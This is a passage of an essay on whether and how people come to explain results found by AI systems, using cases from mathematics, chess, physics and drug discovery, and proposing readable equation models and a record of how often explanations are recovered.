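The same argument applies to scientists' own theories. Scientists also infer these from what they observe, and a rival theory could always make the same predictions by other means. But they rarely rely on one kind of observation. They intervene, measure the parts separately and check whether a theory fits with others that they have already tested. The argument is therefore a reason to demand the same additional evidence for explanations from AI models, rather than to dismiss them as hopeless.

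### What the successful cases had in addition

The argument does not apply to the mathematical cases. Tao explained the counterexample rather than how Claude Fable works, and mathematicians can check his explanation as a proof in its own right, whether or not Claude found the map by the same route.

Chess is nearly as favourable, because people know all the rules. If the explanation for one of AlphaZero's moves is that a particular pawn will become weak, players can check by playing out the position. The study with grandmasters didn't do this systematically, so it is better evidence that people can learn AlphaZero's patterns of play than that they have learned why its moves are good.

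The gravity case fits the argument well. Oh and Jin anticipate the reply that researchers could build the right structure into a model from the start, and answer that the researchers would then be supplying an assumption about the world. Lemos and colleagues supplied two of Newton's laws, but the network learned from the data that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers could then test that formula directly against real orbits. But the formula gives only the strength of gravity. A faithful explanation of the network couldn't have revealed that gravity is curved space and time, as in Einstein's theory.

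The antibiotic team's laboratory tests supported the claim that part of the molecule mattered, because compounds containing it killed bacteria more often. The tests would have supported the claim equally well if the clue had come from a chemist.

### Models that people can read from the start

Researchers could have AI build a model that people can read, instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards. The AI would propose equations whose terms stand for real things, fit them to data, compare them with new measurements and revise them. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), about the work of Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, covers how to constrain, build and interpret such models.

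Suppose an AI system proposes this equation for C, the concentration of the invented kidney drug K in the blood:

dC/dt = −(a + b) × C

Here a is the rate at which the liver breaks K down and b is the rate at which the kidneys remove it. If the data give a = 0.15 and b = 0.05 per hour, half of the drug is gone after about 3.5 hours. A doctor can also use the equation for a patient unlike any in the data. If the patient lacks the liver enzyme, a is zero and half of the drug is gone only after about 14 hours, so the usual dosing schedule would be dangerous. An opaque network trained on the same data might make a good prediction for this patient, but the doctor could not work it out herself.

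A readable model can still be wrong, as hospitals found with Epic's first sepsis model. As with the search for detector designs, a system that tries enough wrong equations will find some that pass a test by luck, so researchers should save a different kind of experiment for the final test.

It is also unclear how often a short, accurate equation exists. Gravity was an ideal case because the true law fits on one line. A protein's shape depends on thousands of atoms, and a model simple enough to read might be much less accurate than AlphaFold. When the readable model is less accurate, people could use the opaque model to make predictions and the readable one to work out when those predictions might fail.

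### How often explanations follow

These successes don't show how often people manage to explain an AI-derived result, because failed attempts usually go unpublished. The Jacobian counterexample and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also drew the attention of many excellent mathematicians, which an obscure result may never get.

OpenAI's October release would be a good place to start recording how often AI-derived proofs are later explained. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that the release contained solutions to 372 open problems, and that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. This shows roughly how often the AI failed to find a proof, but there is no count yet of failures to explain one. Someone could pick 100 of the 372 solutions at random now, before anyone knows which will be easy to explain, and check after one, five and twenty years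 whether they have been explained.

A mathematical result should count as explained only if a mathematician can present the main ideas without AI, say which assumptions the argument needs, and use the method on a new problem. A simplified proof wouldn't be enough, since people can check a short proof without seeing why it works. For a drug or a predictive model, the test should include using the proposed explanation to correctly predict an unfamiliar case that rival explanations get wrong. Each field needs its own record of how often explanations are recovered, because a high rate in mathematics would reveal little about medicine.

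The record should also report the share of results explained by each date, not the average delay. Suppose people explain 30 of the 100 results after six months on average and another 20 after three years, but still haven't explained the other 50 after five years. The average delay would be only 1.5 years, because it leaves out the 50 unexplained results.

Explanations that later turn out to be wrong should count as failures. Otherwise, the navy doctors' theory that acid cured scurvy would have counted as a success for more than a century.
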